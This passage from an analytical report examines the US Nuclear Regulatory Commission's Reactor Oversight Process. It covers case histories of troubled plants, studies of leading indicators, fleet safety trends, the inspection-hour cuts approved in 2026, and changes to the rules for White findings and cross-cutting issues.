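| Arkansas Nuclear One 2 | Event: a 500-ton generator part fell during a lift at Unit 1 in March 2013 | About 3 years in Column 4 | 100% |
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts | Indicators: two scram indicators turned White in late 2013 | Still in Column 4 in 2018; closed in 2019 | 100% |

A steam generator passes heat from the reactor's water to a separate water circuit through thousands of thin tubes, so a broken tube can let radioactive water escape. The tube at Indian Point 2 failed a few weeks before the new process began, so the case shows how the NRC responded, but not whether it could have predicted the failure. GAO, which describes the case without naming the plant, reports that the NRC carried out its most intensive inspection two months after it finalized the Red finding. Inspectors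 found weaknesses in design control, equipment, human performance, emergency planning and how the plant handled its problems. The licensee concluded that it would need several years to fix them.

Fort Calhoun is the best example of inspectors giving warning. They found that the plant was poorly prepared for a flood, and the following summer the Missouri River surrounded it. At Browns Ferry, a valve may have been broken for more than a year before operators tried to use it. The reactor had spent six of its first 13 quarters outside Column 1, but the extra attention this brought had not uncovered the problem with the valve.

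San Onofre's steam generators were nearly new, but their tubes wore out because of a design fault. As at Millstone in the 1990s, none of the indicators covered design. The accident at Arkansas Nuclear One killed a worker and cut off part of the site's electricity supply. Inspectors discovered serious gaps in the plant's flood barriers only after the accident, and those gaps led to another Yellow finding.

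At Pilgrim, the indicators did give the first warning. The indicator for scrams with complications turned White after the third quarter of 2013, and the ordinary scram indicator followed in the fourth, according to the NRC (2014). Both belong to the same cornerstone, so the plant moved to Column 3. In January 2015, a safety relief valve failed. This type of valve keeps reactor pressure from rising too high. The indicators had drawn attention to the plant more than a year earlier, but a count of scrams could not have shown that this valve would fail.

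The NRC rated the valve finding White on 1 September 2015 and moved Pilgrim to Column 4, backdated to the start of the year. The official date is therefore eight months earlier than the actual move. In 2016 Pilgrim and Arkansas Nuclear One, both owned by Entergy, were the only plants in that column, according to POWER's *Pilgrim Plagued With More Unplanned Shutdowns*. Pilgrim's recovery plan covered its safety culture, corrective action program, procedures and site leadership. In 2018 the NRC still had the plant in Column 4 but judged that Entergy was operating it safely, according to RadWaste Monitor.

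An event came first at four of the six plants. But these cases are well known because things went badly, so they probably make the process look worse than it is. If the NRC catches a decline early and the owner corrects it, few people hear about the plant.

Palo Verde in Arizona is closer to that pattern. When its ratings first slipped, the owner blamed isolated incidents and statistical flukes. The extra inspections found more problems, and the reactors moved through Column 3 to Column 4. The owner then replaced the plant's senior managers, and their successors focused on improving the plant instead of defending its record. UCS considers this the process at its best, even though all three reactors spent more than four of the ten years outside Column 1.

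Lochbaum's list of the best performers is less open to the charge of picking notorious cases, because he published it before most of the trouble began. Ten reactors had stayed in Column 1 for all 40 quarters. Three of them, San Onofre 3, Arkansas Nuclear One 2 and Pilgrim, were in serious trouble within about five years. Ten reactors are too few for a reliable estimate, but a perfect record over ten years clearly did not guarantee good performance over the next five.

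### Lochbaum's counts of time in each column

In an average quarter of the first decade, 80 reactors were in Column 1, 17 in Column 2, four in Column 3, two in Column 4 and none in Column 5. Twenty reactors spent at least 40 percent of the decade outside Column 1, and the worst, Oconee 1 in South Carolina, spent 67.5 percent. Lochbaum concluded that the decade had been more good than bad but that the process let plants stay in poor condition for too long. He thought the record of those 20 reactors suggested that neither SALP nor its replacement was effective.

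This complaint is mainly about correction, since the NRC had already noticed these plants and placed them outside Column 1. The problem may also be smaller than the 40 percent figure suggests, because a finding counted for at least four quarters under the rules of the time. Four unrelated White findings in ten years could keep a reactor out of Column 1 for 16 of 40 quarters, even if the licensee fixed each problem immediately.

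That cannot explain the longest stays. Lochbaum (2015), in *Nuclear Safety Imperfection*, extended the count to 56 quarters and found that both reactors at Point Beach in Wisconsin had spent 16 of them in Column 4. The average reactor had spent 44 quarters in Column 1, and half of the country's reactors had never been in Column 4 or 5. NRC inspectors had told GAO that long stays in Column 4 happen because the problems are deep-rooted and because inspectors wait until a correction has been in place for a while to see whether it works.

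By 2015 Lochbaum no longer held the NRC responsible. He wrote that the agency was doing its job by giving poor ratings and sending more inspectors, and that company directors had to do the rest. He also took the differences between reactors as evidence that the NRC did not give good ratings just "for showing up".

In his 2011 review, Lochbaum had raised a more serious doubt about the ratings. Each of the NRC's four regions had five or six reactors outside Column 1 in an average quarter, and he suspected that the number depended on how many inspectors were available. People inside the NRC had told him that managers once reduced a Yellow finding to Green because they had nobody to send for the extra inspections. He also heard that managers had raised a Green finding to White in another case because they wanted a closer look at the plant.

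The regional figures do little to support this theory. If about 22 percent of each region's reactors were outside Column 1, as in the country as a whole, the regions would have roughly 6, 7, 5 and 5 such reactors. The actual averages, rounded to whole reactors, were 6, 6, 6 and 5. The anecdotes would be more troubling if true, but they are second-hand, and UCS itself calls the evidence circumstantial. Lochbaum asked the NRC to compare the timing of its findings with the availability of its inspectors, which would be a fair way to settle the question.

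### Studies of what predicts trouble

*Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nichols, Marcus and colleagues, 1992) looked for leading indicators for the NRC well before the present process existed. It used data from 1985 and 1986 to predict each plant's scrams, safety system failures and other results in 1987 and 1988. The possible predictors included the plant's earlier results, violations and SALP grades, and its owner's finances. Earlier results were the most consistent predictor, and the other useful predictors varied with the result being predicted.

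This gives some support for using indicators, because it means a bad year is not just bad luck. But a model that relies on past results is better at identifying plants already doing badly than good plants about to decline. Nichols and colleagues warned that their results could not predict when an individual plant would have problems.

Nine years later, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, sponsored a search for earlier signs. Ayres, Wreathall and Merritt (2001), in *Predictive Validity of Leading Indicators*, recruited two plants but could do statistical tests at only one. Their results for periods of normal operation were contradictory, partly because the measures varied little. They then compared the months before two shutdowns. Before the one that went badly, the plant had larger backlogs of maintenance and engineering work and had spent less on training.

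Two shutdowns at one plant cannot establish this as a general rule, though many engineers would expect it. For normal operation, Ayres and colleagues also compared 19 measures with three outcomes at different time lags, and with so many comparisons some will look strong by chance. They acknowledged that they had not been able to test the idea fully.

Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the NRC and the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had much better data. In the summer of 2010, 2,876 workers at 63 of the country's 65 sites answered a survey about safety culture. They compared each site's average score with its results in the same year and the next. A negative correlation means sites with better scores had fewer problems.

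| Measure of the site's performance | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Findings tagged with a cross-cutting aspect | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Allegations to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Action Matrix column | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.30 |

Sites with poor scores thus tended to be in higher columns a year later, as expected of a leading indicator. The link was weak, since a correlation of −0.30 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation between sites. The team also tried to predict the 2011 column from all nine parts of the survey, but after adjustment for the number of parts, this model explained none of the variation. A single survey cannot show whether the relationship holds in other years. The team did not adjust for each site's column in 2010, so some sites with poor scores may already have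 been in trouble.

Even in GAO's earlier data, where cross-cutting issues looked more promising, they would have produced mostly false alarms as a forecast of serious trouble. All five plants that reached Column 4 between 2001 and 2005 had a substantive issue in human performance or problem solving, but in some cases the NRC may have raised it only after the plant reached Column 4. Between 13 and 30 plants had a substantive issue in any given year, so in the peak year at least 25 of the 30 were not among those five. The NRC itself concluded in 2014 that the issues were not a precursor to decline.

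None of these studies tests whether having many Green findings predicts more serious problems at a plant. The counts vary enough for such a study, since sites received from 15 to 141 Green findings in the five years GAO examined. A researcher would have to compare plants within the same region, because the regions differed so much in how readily they wrote findings.

### Fleet trends since 2000

The four trends mentioned earlier are King's main evidence that the industry has improved:

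| Measure | Change | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|
| Accident sequence precursors per year | Down about 60% | 2000 to 2024 |
| Scrams per year | Down by about half | First five years and the years since 2020 |
| Findings above Green per year | Down about 70% | 2000–2014 and the years since 2015 |
| Indicators outside the Green band per year | Down 86% | 2000–2014 and 2015–2024 |

The industry also cites the columns. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) reports that about 75 percent of reactors were in Column 1 in the first year of the process, and that all of them were at the end of 2019.

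Plant closures explain little of this. Thirteen reactors closed during the period and four started or restarted, but King reports that the results are essentially the same when calculated per reactor. A more serious concern is that the worst plants closed, leaving a better group behind. *Reactor Performance* (2024), from Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, lists each reactor's average column from late 2000 to the end of 2023. The 13 closed reactors had a mean of 1.37, somewhat worse than the whole fleet's 1.22, but they were so few that leaving them out would lower the fleet's average by less than 0.02.

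Changes in how the NRC rates findings are a bigger problem. Besides the new thresholds for security, King attributes much of the drop in findings above Green to modifications that helped plants cope with failures. Suppose the badly fitted fan belt described earlier is at a plant that then buys a portable generator, which would prevent core damage in four out of five cases where the belt might have caused it. The belt's added risk would fall from 4 to 0.8 in a million, and the finding would be Green instead of White. The plant is safer, but its mechanics are as careless as before and the NRC is less likely to notice.

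Green findings give a rough idea of how much the quality of work has changed. King separates findings that inspectors identified from "self-revealed" ones, where the problem affected the plant's equipment or operation. Self-revealed findings depend less on how strictly inspectors apply the more-than-minor test, and they fell by 25 to 50 percent over 20 years. This suggests real improvement, but less than the fall in White, Yellow and Red findings would imply. Scrams rose slightly in 2023 and 2024.

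It is harder to say whether the Reactor Oversight Process caused the improvement. It applied to every operating reactor from almost the same date, so there is no comparison group, and the improvement had begun long before. NEI counted 285 unplanned reactor trips, or scrams, in 1988 and 100 in 1999, a fall of about 65 percent in the 11 years before the new process. Over the next 19 years the count fell another 56 percent, to 44. The process may have helped sustain the trend, but there is no sign that it accelerated the decline. King credits the improvement to modifications, better maintenance and backup equipment, among other things.

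The trends are even weaker evidence of how well the process detects decline. If the number of declining plants fell by half and the process always missed half of them, the number of alarms would still fall by half. The precursor figures are the most reassuring because they suggest that dangerous faults and events fell as well as bad ratings. But they do not show whether the NRC had noticed problems beforehand at the plants where precursors still occurred. King used the trends to justify fewer inspections, but acknowledged that they could not show exactly how many hours the NRC needs to assess a plant effectively.

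### The NRC's self-assessments

The NRC has assessed the process every year since it began, using its own data and comments from staff and outsiders. Few outsiders took part in the early years. According to GAO, the NRC's 2005 public survey drew 21 responses. Some reviews questioned basic parts of the design. An NRC working group recommended thoroughly re-examining the threshold for Column 3 and the use of cross-cutting issues, the two subjects on which it had received the most comments.

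In April 2025 the commissioners suspended parts of this work for 2024 and 2025. They cited similar reviews required by the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up the approval of new reactors and make the NRC more efficient. Herrera recorded that the suspension covered the annual self-assessment report to the commissioners and the senior managers' yearly meeting about the worst plants, unless a plant's results were bad enough to require the meeting. The commissioners told the staff to keep the information public by other means and to consider whether future annual reports would be worth the effort.

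The NRC staff still rated their own performance for 2025 on 17 measures, scoring 12 green, two yellow and three red. According to the NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the red measures were completing the baseline inspections, issuing inspection reports, and giving resident inspectors varied experience to keep them objective. The yellow measures were the number of fully qualified staff and continuous staffing at plants. The NRC blamed four of the five poor results on the federal shutdown in late 2025 and expected them to recover in 2026.

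These five measures show whether the NRC did the work it had planned, but not whether that work revealed which plants were declining. In the comprehensive review of baseline inspections that led to King's proposals, the staff also considered what each inspection procedure had found, how much its subject mattered for safety, and the risk of not inspecting it. To learn what the procedures had missed, they would also have had to check, for each precursor or other serious event, what inspectors had looked at beforehand and how the NRC had rated the plant.

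## Reductions in inspection hours, 2018 to 2026

In March and April 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved the deepest cuts in inspection since the Reactor Oversight Process began. The agency puts the reduction at 38 percent of baseline hours, but it is probably about 42 percent once changes the commissioners made when they voted are included. NRC staff proposed much smaller cuts in 2018 and 2019 but later withdrew those proposals.

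### The first attempt, 2018 to 2021

In January 2018 the NRC's top staff official asked for ideas to transform how the agency regulates. The industry responded that September with 27 recommendations for the oversight process. NEI sent them to Ho Nieh, then an NRC official (NEI, 2019). Nieh was the agency's chairman by the time of the 2026 cuts.

Power Magazine's *NRC Staff Recommends Scaling Back Reactor Inspections* describes the industry's main complaint, that baseline inspections took about 30 percent more hours than in 1999. The industry wanted a 20 percent cut overall, and at least 25 percent at plants with nothing worse than Green in the past year. NRC staff counted planned hours instead of the hours inspectors spent, and found an increase of just over 10 percent. Most of the increase came from security orders after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the planned hours for reactor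 safety had fallen.

The staff proposed less than the industry had asked for. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Monthly Public Meeting* (Govan, 2021) describes the staff's two papers. The 2018 paper would have merged several engineering inspections and put them on a four-year cycle, with one inspection each year. It also raised the possibility of letting a licensee replace one of them with a self-assessment. The 2019 paper, NRC's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Reactor Oversight Process* (2019), would have trimmed several baseline inspections and moved the team inspection of each plant's corrective action program from every two years to every three.

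The day before the NRC released the 2019 paper, House Democrats led by Frank Pallone warned in a letter that cutting corners might eventually lead to a disaster, according to Utility Dive. They also complained that the NRC had not told the public enough about its plans. *Feds may cut reactor oversight* (Fairmont Sentinel, 2019) reports that NRC staff had disagreed considerably about the cuts, and that Commissioner Jeff Baran opposed reducing inspections to save money. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) printed an objection to giving good performers fewer inspections, arguing that baseline inspections had always been meant as the minimum.

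Critics also doubted the industry's high ratings. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that 94 of 98 reactors were in Column 1 in mid-2019 and compared this to grade inflation. Either excellent plants or lenient thresholds would produce that number, so it isn't enough to show whether the ratings were inflated.

In August 2021 the commissioners let the staff withdraw both papers. The staff said they had new information to consider and wanted to consult inspectors, the industry and the public again. They dropped the idea of self-assessment, which neither they nor the industry still supported. The four-year engineering cycle returned in revised form in January 2023, but the team inspection of the corrective action program stayed on a two-year cycle.

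### The ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300

Two mandates revived the effort. Section 507 of the ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to report to Congress on specific improvements to its oversight and inspection programmes. In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump directed the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process and its security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks. The order let the NRC decide which burdens were unnecessary, but it set the direction of change before the staff had reviewed the evidence.

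The first cut came on 1 July 2025 and did not need the commissioners' approval. The NRC's manual sets a minimum and a maximum number of items, called samples, to examine for each type of inspection. Inspectors had normally aimed for a number in between, but the staff told them to aim for the minimum.

The range for fire protection inspections had been 16 to 24 samples, so an inspector who aimed for the middle would have examined 20. The July 2025 instruction lowered that target to 16, the bottom of the range. In February 2026 King proposed a new range of 12 to 20, which would lower the target to 12. King called the new range a slight reduction, but the two steps together would remove 40 percent of the samples. The NRC's review of plants' risk models had found that fires inside the plant contribute significantly to core damage frequency.

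### The new programme by area

King's proposal covered the whole baseline programme. The table compares annual inspection hours at a typical two-reactor site under the January 2025 target and the new minimum. The percentages are calculated from these hours and differ from King's by up to two percentage points.

| Area | Before | Proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
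| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Problem resolution, indicators and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | −50% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

Resident inspectors no longer have five separate procedures, including the one for checking indicators. The staff moved the most important parts of each into other procedures. One of the five covered flood protection, the subject of the Yellow finding that gave early warning at Fort Calhoun. Inspectors can still examine flood protection when they check a plant's readiness for severe weather or walk through its equipment. King also reduced the time for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the problem inspectors missed at Davis-Besse.

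These changes free 232 hours of the resident inspectors' time at each site every year. King planned to have the residents spend much of it helping with inspections that regional specialists used to do alone, and to reserve the rest for supplemental inspections and unexpected events.

Specialists now inspect most parts of emergency preparedness every two years instead of every year. If a company runs part of its emergency programme centrally for several plants, specialists need to inspect that part only once per inspection period. Inspectors now use four radiation protection procedures instead of seven, and they can complete one of the four entirely from their offices.

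The commissioners approved the security changes separately on 3 April. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that two new procedures replace eight of the previous 11. The most disputed change concerns mock attacks on the plants, which federal law requires at least every three years. The NRC has been running these exercises with its own mock attackers, but after the current cycle licensees will run them and the NRC will observe.

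The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects that this phases out an independent inspection that Congress required after the 2001 attacks. In the current cycle, a licensee may already write the detailed scenario itself, although the NRC still picks the targets and attack routes and reviews the scenario. A company that designs its own test has a reason to make it easy, so the test's rigor depends largely on how closely the NRC reviews the scenario.

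### What the commissioners changed in March 2026

On 25 March the commissioners approved King's programme with two important changes. King had wanted to abolish the regular team inspection of the corrective action program and give its work to the resident inspectors. The commissioners kept the inspection but reduced it from every two years to every three, cut the team from four inspectors to two, and limited it to the corrective action program. Commissioner David Wright argued that a team from outside the plant brings a fresh perspective (*Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*).

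The commissioners' second change deepened a proposed cut to engineering inspections. Under the system introduced in 2023, every four years each site received one large inspection of 490 hours and three smaller ones of 210 hours each, an average of 280 hours a year. King proposed a single 175-hour inspection every year. At Nieh's suggestion, the commissioners chose one every three years instead, or about 58 hours a year, 79 percent below the old average.

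In their written votes, three of the five commissioners had wanted to keep the annual inspection, at least temporarily. Weaver, in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, preferred two years of annual inspections before a move to a three-year cycle. Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano wanted to keep inspections annual until the NRC had reviewed how well the new ones worked. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, pointed out that the staff themselves had called yearly contact with engineering specialists a key mechanism of the new programme.

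The NRC did not update its headline figure. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, a summary from after the vote, still gives 38 percent, which is the figure for King's original proposal. Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of NRC staff slides, supply the numbers for a correction. The team inspection that the commissioners kept adds 35 hours a year, and the less frequent engineering inspection removes about 117. If everything else stayed as King proposed, the new total is

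1,245 + 35 − 117 = 1,163 hours a year,

or 42 percent below 2,018.

The trend in inspection hours also depends on the starting year. King compared the recent programme's 2,012 hours with about 2,165 in 2000, which makes inspection look almost constant for 25 years. Crowell called this somewhat misleading because hours had peaked at nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The new total is less than half that peak.

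### The case for fewer inspections

The main argument, as Weaver put it, is that the plants have become safer while inspection hours have stayed roughly the same, so the NRC can inspect less without compromising safety. He cited the falling numbers of precursors, scrams and serious findings, and the backup equipment that plants installed after Fukushima. Those trends probably reflect real improvement, but the plants have never operated under this process with so little inspection, so their record cannot show how safely they will run now.

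A second argument concerns what each hour of inspection achieves. King's staff calculated the findings per hour for each procedure and used AI tools to look for overlaps between procedures. Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the NRC's reactor office, told employees that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness take a lot of time and produce few findings, because licensees now run these programmes well. Nilsen's CNN report, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, quotes his remarks.

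This would be a strong argument for moving inspectors from quiet areas to risky ones. The NRC moved some work between procedures, but it cut far more hours than it moved, and it cut the most from reactor safety. To justify those cuts, the agency also has to show that inspectors have little left to find in the riskiest areas.

Regional offices and licensees told the NRC that the largest of the old engineering inspections was hard to prepare for and schedule, and inspectors were returning to subjects they had covered in earlier cycles. Smaller teams can choose their subjects based on what has recently gone wrong at a plant. The NRC also kept at least two resident inspectors at every site, so it will still have someone there every day.

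### The case against

King's own list of drawbacks is one of the best statements of the opposing case. Without large teams that study a plant's design in depth, the NRC may miss hidden faults. With less inspection overall, it may take longer to notice the underlying causes of a decline. Inspectors with more freedom to choose their samples may also apply the programme differently between regions, which was GAO's complaint in 2013.

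The head of the NRC's Midwestern office formally refused to endorse King's paper. The text of the objection is not public, but King says it concerned the new test for documenting findings, which lets inspectors leave more small problems out of their reports. Crowell summarises a dissenting staff view, apparently the same one, that the danger was in combining this test with the loss of the team inspection. Small problems would then appear only in the licensee's own records, and no outside team would regularly check how the licensee handled them. The commissioners answered part of this objection by keeping a smaller team.

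Marzano shared the concern about changing several safeguards at once, and feared that the NRC would react to problems instead of preventing them. He also worried about the resident inspectors, whose total workload falls but who have to cover subjects that specialists used to cover. He wanted the NRC to find out what training they lacked.

Crowell warned against repeating a mistake from before Three Mile Island, when the NRC was so focused on licensing new plants that it neglected the ones already running. Under the March decision, the staff were to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency moves resources away from oversight. Crowell doubted that short training courses could make inspectors and licensing reviewers interchangeable.

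An unnamed NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including some significant safety problems. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but thought the NRC would overlook more problems and lose more staff.

The NRC's main safeguard is that it can restore inspections if performance declines significantly. Restoring them would require qualified inspectors, but GAO reported in September 2026 that the agency had a net loss of about 500 staff in the two years to June. The tool the NRC was developing to identify its most important staffing needs was also behind schedule.

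The March decision also does not define a significant decline. A threshold chosen in advance would make bad results harder to dismiss. On 18 September Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the congressional subcommittees that handle the NRC's budget, asked the agency what results would make it restore a requirement it had dropped. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), also asked for every formal staff objection to the changes under the executive order. They supported making the NRC more efficient but doubted that it had studied the combined effect of so many changes.

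### Is an inspection without serious findings dispensable?

King based the argument for dropping the team inspection on ten years of results from the procedure for problem resolution. Inspectors had made 972 findings under it, more than under any other procedure. Twelve were White. Resident and regional inspectors had made all twelve during their daily work or when following up selected problems, and none came from the team inspection.

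How strongly this result reflects on the teams depends on how many of the 972 findings they made. If they made half, and their findings were as likely to be White as other inspectors' findings, the chance that all 12 White findings would come from other inspectors is about one in 4,000. If they made only a tenth, the chance is 28 percent, and the result could easily be luck.

The teams are still needed even if they really are less likely to make White findings. A team that discovers that a licensee closes problem reports too early has found a weakness that could affect any equipment in the plant, but it may have no equipment failure, such as a broken pump, to put into a risk model. If the licensee then improves its program, it may prevent a serious fault. Crowell made a similar point when he wrote that King's argument misrepresented the purpose of the inspection.

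Marzano applied this reasoning to engineering inspections, which look for equipment that is close to failing. Since a design fault can stay hidden until an accident, a low count of serious findings is weak evidence of how well the equipment would work in one. The staff also used different standards for different inspections. They reduced emergency preparedness inspections because these had revealed few significant problems. Problem resolution inspections had produced the most findings of all, but the staff objected that the teams' findings were not serious enough.

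However, one could defend any inspection this way, whatever the evidence. The 2001 team inspection at Davis-Besse had a good purpose but missed the acid on the vessel head. The NRC could test the teams' value by checking, for each White finding that someone else made, whether the previous team report had criticised the relevant part of the licensee's program. If the reports had seldom done so, King's proposal would look much stronger.

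### Implementation and the reviews due by 2028

The new engineering inspection took effect on 1 July 2026. NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026) calls for two or three inspectors to spend about two weeks on it, for a total of 175 to 210 hours. One of its sample plans, for a plant whose emergency generators keep failing, covers six subjects, most of them about the generators. Teams concentrate on engineering work from the previous four years, so they are less likely to find old design faults like those at Millstone.

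Some wider changes were still pending in autumn 2026. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the agency had only just proposed its new rules for reactor licensing and oversight under the executive order. Staff can also change the oversight process further without a vote, because the commissioners decided in January 2026 that such changes are normally no longer policy matters. Morgan Lewis notes that staff may announce these changes in internal notes that the NRC does not always publish.

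The NRC has planned several reviews:

| Review | Due |
|---|---|
| Plan for moving to mock attacks run by licensees | June 2028 |
| New engineering inspection | 24 months after it starts, or about July 2028 |
| Effectiveness of the revised programme | December 2028 (target) |
| Agreement with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | After the December 2028 review |
| Combined effect of these and other regulatory changes | Within 24 months of the final rules under the executive order |

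The engineering review replaces a review, due after January 2027, of the 2023 system, so the NRC dropped that system before finishing its evaluation. Commissioner Crowell asked for a list by the end of 2026 of signs that the changes were doing harm, and Commissioner Marzano wanted a second assessment in December 2029, after a full three-year cycle. The March decision did not require the list or the second assessment.

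The 2028 reviews will have little evidence. If the NRC spreads the engineering inspections evenly over three years, about a third of the sites will not have had one by July 2028. Serious events are also too rare to reveal a modest decline in safety so soon. At the average rate of the ten years to 2024, the industry would have about 15 accident sequence precursors in two years, and chance would often move that number up or down by four. If the true rate rose by a quarter, the expected number would be between 18 and 19, an increase the NRC could not reliably distinguish from chance. Green findings are more numerous, but the new rules for documenting them will lower the count even if the plants do not change.

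## Changes in which problems count, 2015 to 2026

The NRC can also reduce oversight without cancelling inspections, by changing which problems count against a plant. When inspectors find a fault in a pump, the consequences depend on whether they document it and on how many documented faults move a plant to a higher column of the Action Matrix. From 2015 to 2026 the agency changed several of these rules, and most of the changes made it easier for a plant to stay in the first two columns.

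### Three Whites instead of two

Under the original rules, two White inputs in the same cornerstone put a plant in Column 3, which brought about 200 hours of extra inspection, versus about 40 in Column 2. The Nuclear Energy Institute complained in 2014 that this threshold drove licensees to fight preliminary White ratings. On 2 December 2015 the commissioners raised the threshold to three White inputs, and NRC (2015) announced that the change would take effect in January.

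NRC's *Recommendation to Revise the Definition of Degraded Cornerstone* (2015) gives the staff's reasoning. Several designers of the process told them that a panel of experts had chosen two as a cautious number, so the staff looked for a basis in risk. They examined 21 White findings from 2011 to 2014, which had added an average of 4.4 in a million per year to core damage frequency. Yellow begins at 10 in a million:

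2 × 4.4 = 8.8 in a million (White)

3 × 4.4 = 13.2 in a million (Yellow)

Since 2000, 31 plants had entered Column 3 on two Whites alone, and only six of them later had further problems that would have put them there anyway. The other 25 would have stayed in Column 2 under the new rule. This would have saved the NRC 160 hours of inspection per plant, or about 4,000 hours in 15 years, which is roughly two years of baseline inspection at one site. Licensees would probably have saved much more, because they have to prepare for these inspections.

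The staff also read the previous ten years of inspection reports on such plants and found little evidence of serious weaknesses at most of them. Some colleagues objected that licensees had fixed many weaknesses while preparing for the inspection, so the reports understated how bad the plants had been. They also pointed out that newer risk models gave credit for operators' recovery actions, so a fault had to be worse than in 2000 to be rated White. The commissioners addressed part of the concern by telling inspectors to look harder for common causes when a plant had two Whites in one cornerstone.

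### The 2019 proposals on labels and duration

In June 2019 NRC staff proposed calling White findings "low" in significance instead of "low to moderate", and Yellow findings "moderate" instead of "substantial", as Morgan Lewis reported. They also wanted to end the rule that a finding counts for at least four quarters. Their proposal for indicators was stricter. According to Power Magazine, a White indicator would have counted until the supplemental inspection was complete.

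The NRC's *Staff Plan on Recommendations from SECY-18-0113 and SECY-19-0067* lists these ideas among those the staff withdrew in August 2021 and planned to reconsider. The agency ended the four-quarter minimum in 2023 and adopted the milder labels in 2026.

The change in how long a finding counts can move a plant between columns, whereas the labels only make a mild response easier to defend. Suppose a plant receives a White finding in January and passes its supplemental inspection in May. Under the old rule, the finding could still combine with another White finding in September. Now it stops counting in May. This rewards quick repairs, but a plant that receives a new White finding every six months and fixes each problem promptly will never have two findings counted at once.

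The NRC staff turned down other requests in 2019. The industry wanted the NRC to describe both Column 1 and Column 2 as "normal regulatory performance", but the staff replied that a White had always meant a departure from normal. The staff also took no action on a proposal to keep problems out of the Action Matrix if the licensee had found them itself.

### White findings since January 2026

The commissioners adopted that last idea for White findings in January 2026, on Gavrilas's recommendation. If the licensee identifies the problem, the finding no longer enters the Action Matrix, so a plant with no other input above Green stays in Column 1. Inspectors still check the repair, but with less effort than a Column 2 inspection requires. Gavrilas estimated that licensees had identified about a fifth of the White findings from 2015 to 2024.

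This removes a disincentive to search for hidden faults. But a White finding measures added risk, which is the same whoever discovers the fault. Licensees also now have a reason to argue about who found it. Gavrilas planned to widen the definition of "licensee-identified" to include problems exposed by a "good questioning attitude" among plant staff. In their written decision, the commissioners told the NRC staff to define the term clearly for White findings.

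The commissioners also decided that White inputs alone, however many, would no longer move a plant beyond Column 2. That now takes a Yellow or Red input. All five commissioners supported the credit for self-identified findings, but the vote on the change to Whites was three to two, according to the individual votes published by the NRC. In *Commissioner Marzano’s comments on SECY-25-0045*, Marzano called the change to Whites premature, because the credit might remove so many Whites that the existing threshold would be about right.

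Gavrilas argued that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated Whites since 2015. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, took this as a sign that the rule might be working. The higher threshold that took effect in January 2016 also partly explains it. Still, White and more serious findings have become about 70 percent rarer. If they occur independently, pairs should have become about 90 percent rarer (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so even under the old rule, the number of plants entering Column 3 this way would have fallen from about two a year to about one every five years.

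Another argument was that the NRC should treat Whites like Greens, which never move a plant to a higher column, however many it has. In 2015 the agency's staff had explained why the two differ. The Green band covers several orders of magnitude of risk, so counting Green findings is a poor way to estimate their combined risk, whereas the White band covers only a factor of ten. The staff also calculated that three average Whites carry as much risk as a Yellow, but the NRC now responds to them less strongly.

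Nieh (2025) defended the change in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, arguing that the process "was not designed to be a predictive program". He trusted resident inspectors to notice a decline. The NRC can still add inspections by deviating from the matrix, but someone now has to propose and justify inspections that used to be automatic.

Pilgrim is the best argument for the old rule. On 28 August 2015 the staff reported that only two licensees had ever reached Column 4 on White inputs alone, neither in the previous ten years. Five days later, NRC (2015) announced the White finding that made Pilgrim the third. An NRC commissioner said, in remarks that Nuclear Plant Journal printed in 2019, that the Whites had led inspectors to look more closely and find major problems. The same three Whites would have put Pilgrim in Column 3 under the 2016 rules and would put it in Column 2 today.

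### Cross-cutting issues

Gavrilas considered abolishing cross-cutting issues but recommended simplifying them, and the commissioners agreed by three votes to two. Inspectors now tag documented findings with one of three broad areas (human performance, problem solving or workers' freedom to raise concerns) instead of one of 23 narrower causes.

The NRC had already made it harder for a pattern of tags to have any consequence. From 2015, it recognised a theme only after six findings with the same narrow cause within 12 months, up from four, and declared a cross-cutting issue only after the theme had lasted three assessment periods. Between 2015 and the 2025 proposal, plants crossed the thresholds 18 times, and the NRC declared two issues. The old threshold would have produced 89 themes, about half of them lasting only one period.

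A later NRC review found more value in the tags than the 2014 review did. Plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within a year, and nearly twice as likely to have an accident sequence precursor. A theme is useful but weak evidence about any one plant. If 5 percent of plants without a theme left Column 1 in a year, about 10 percent of plants with one would, and the theme would be a false alarm for the other 90 percent.

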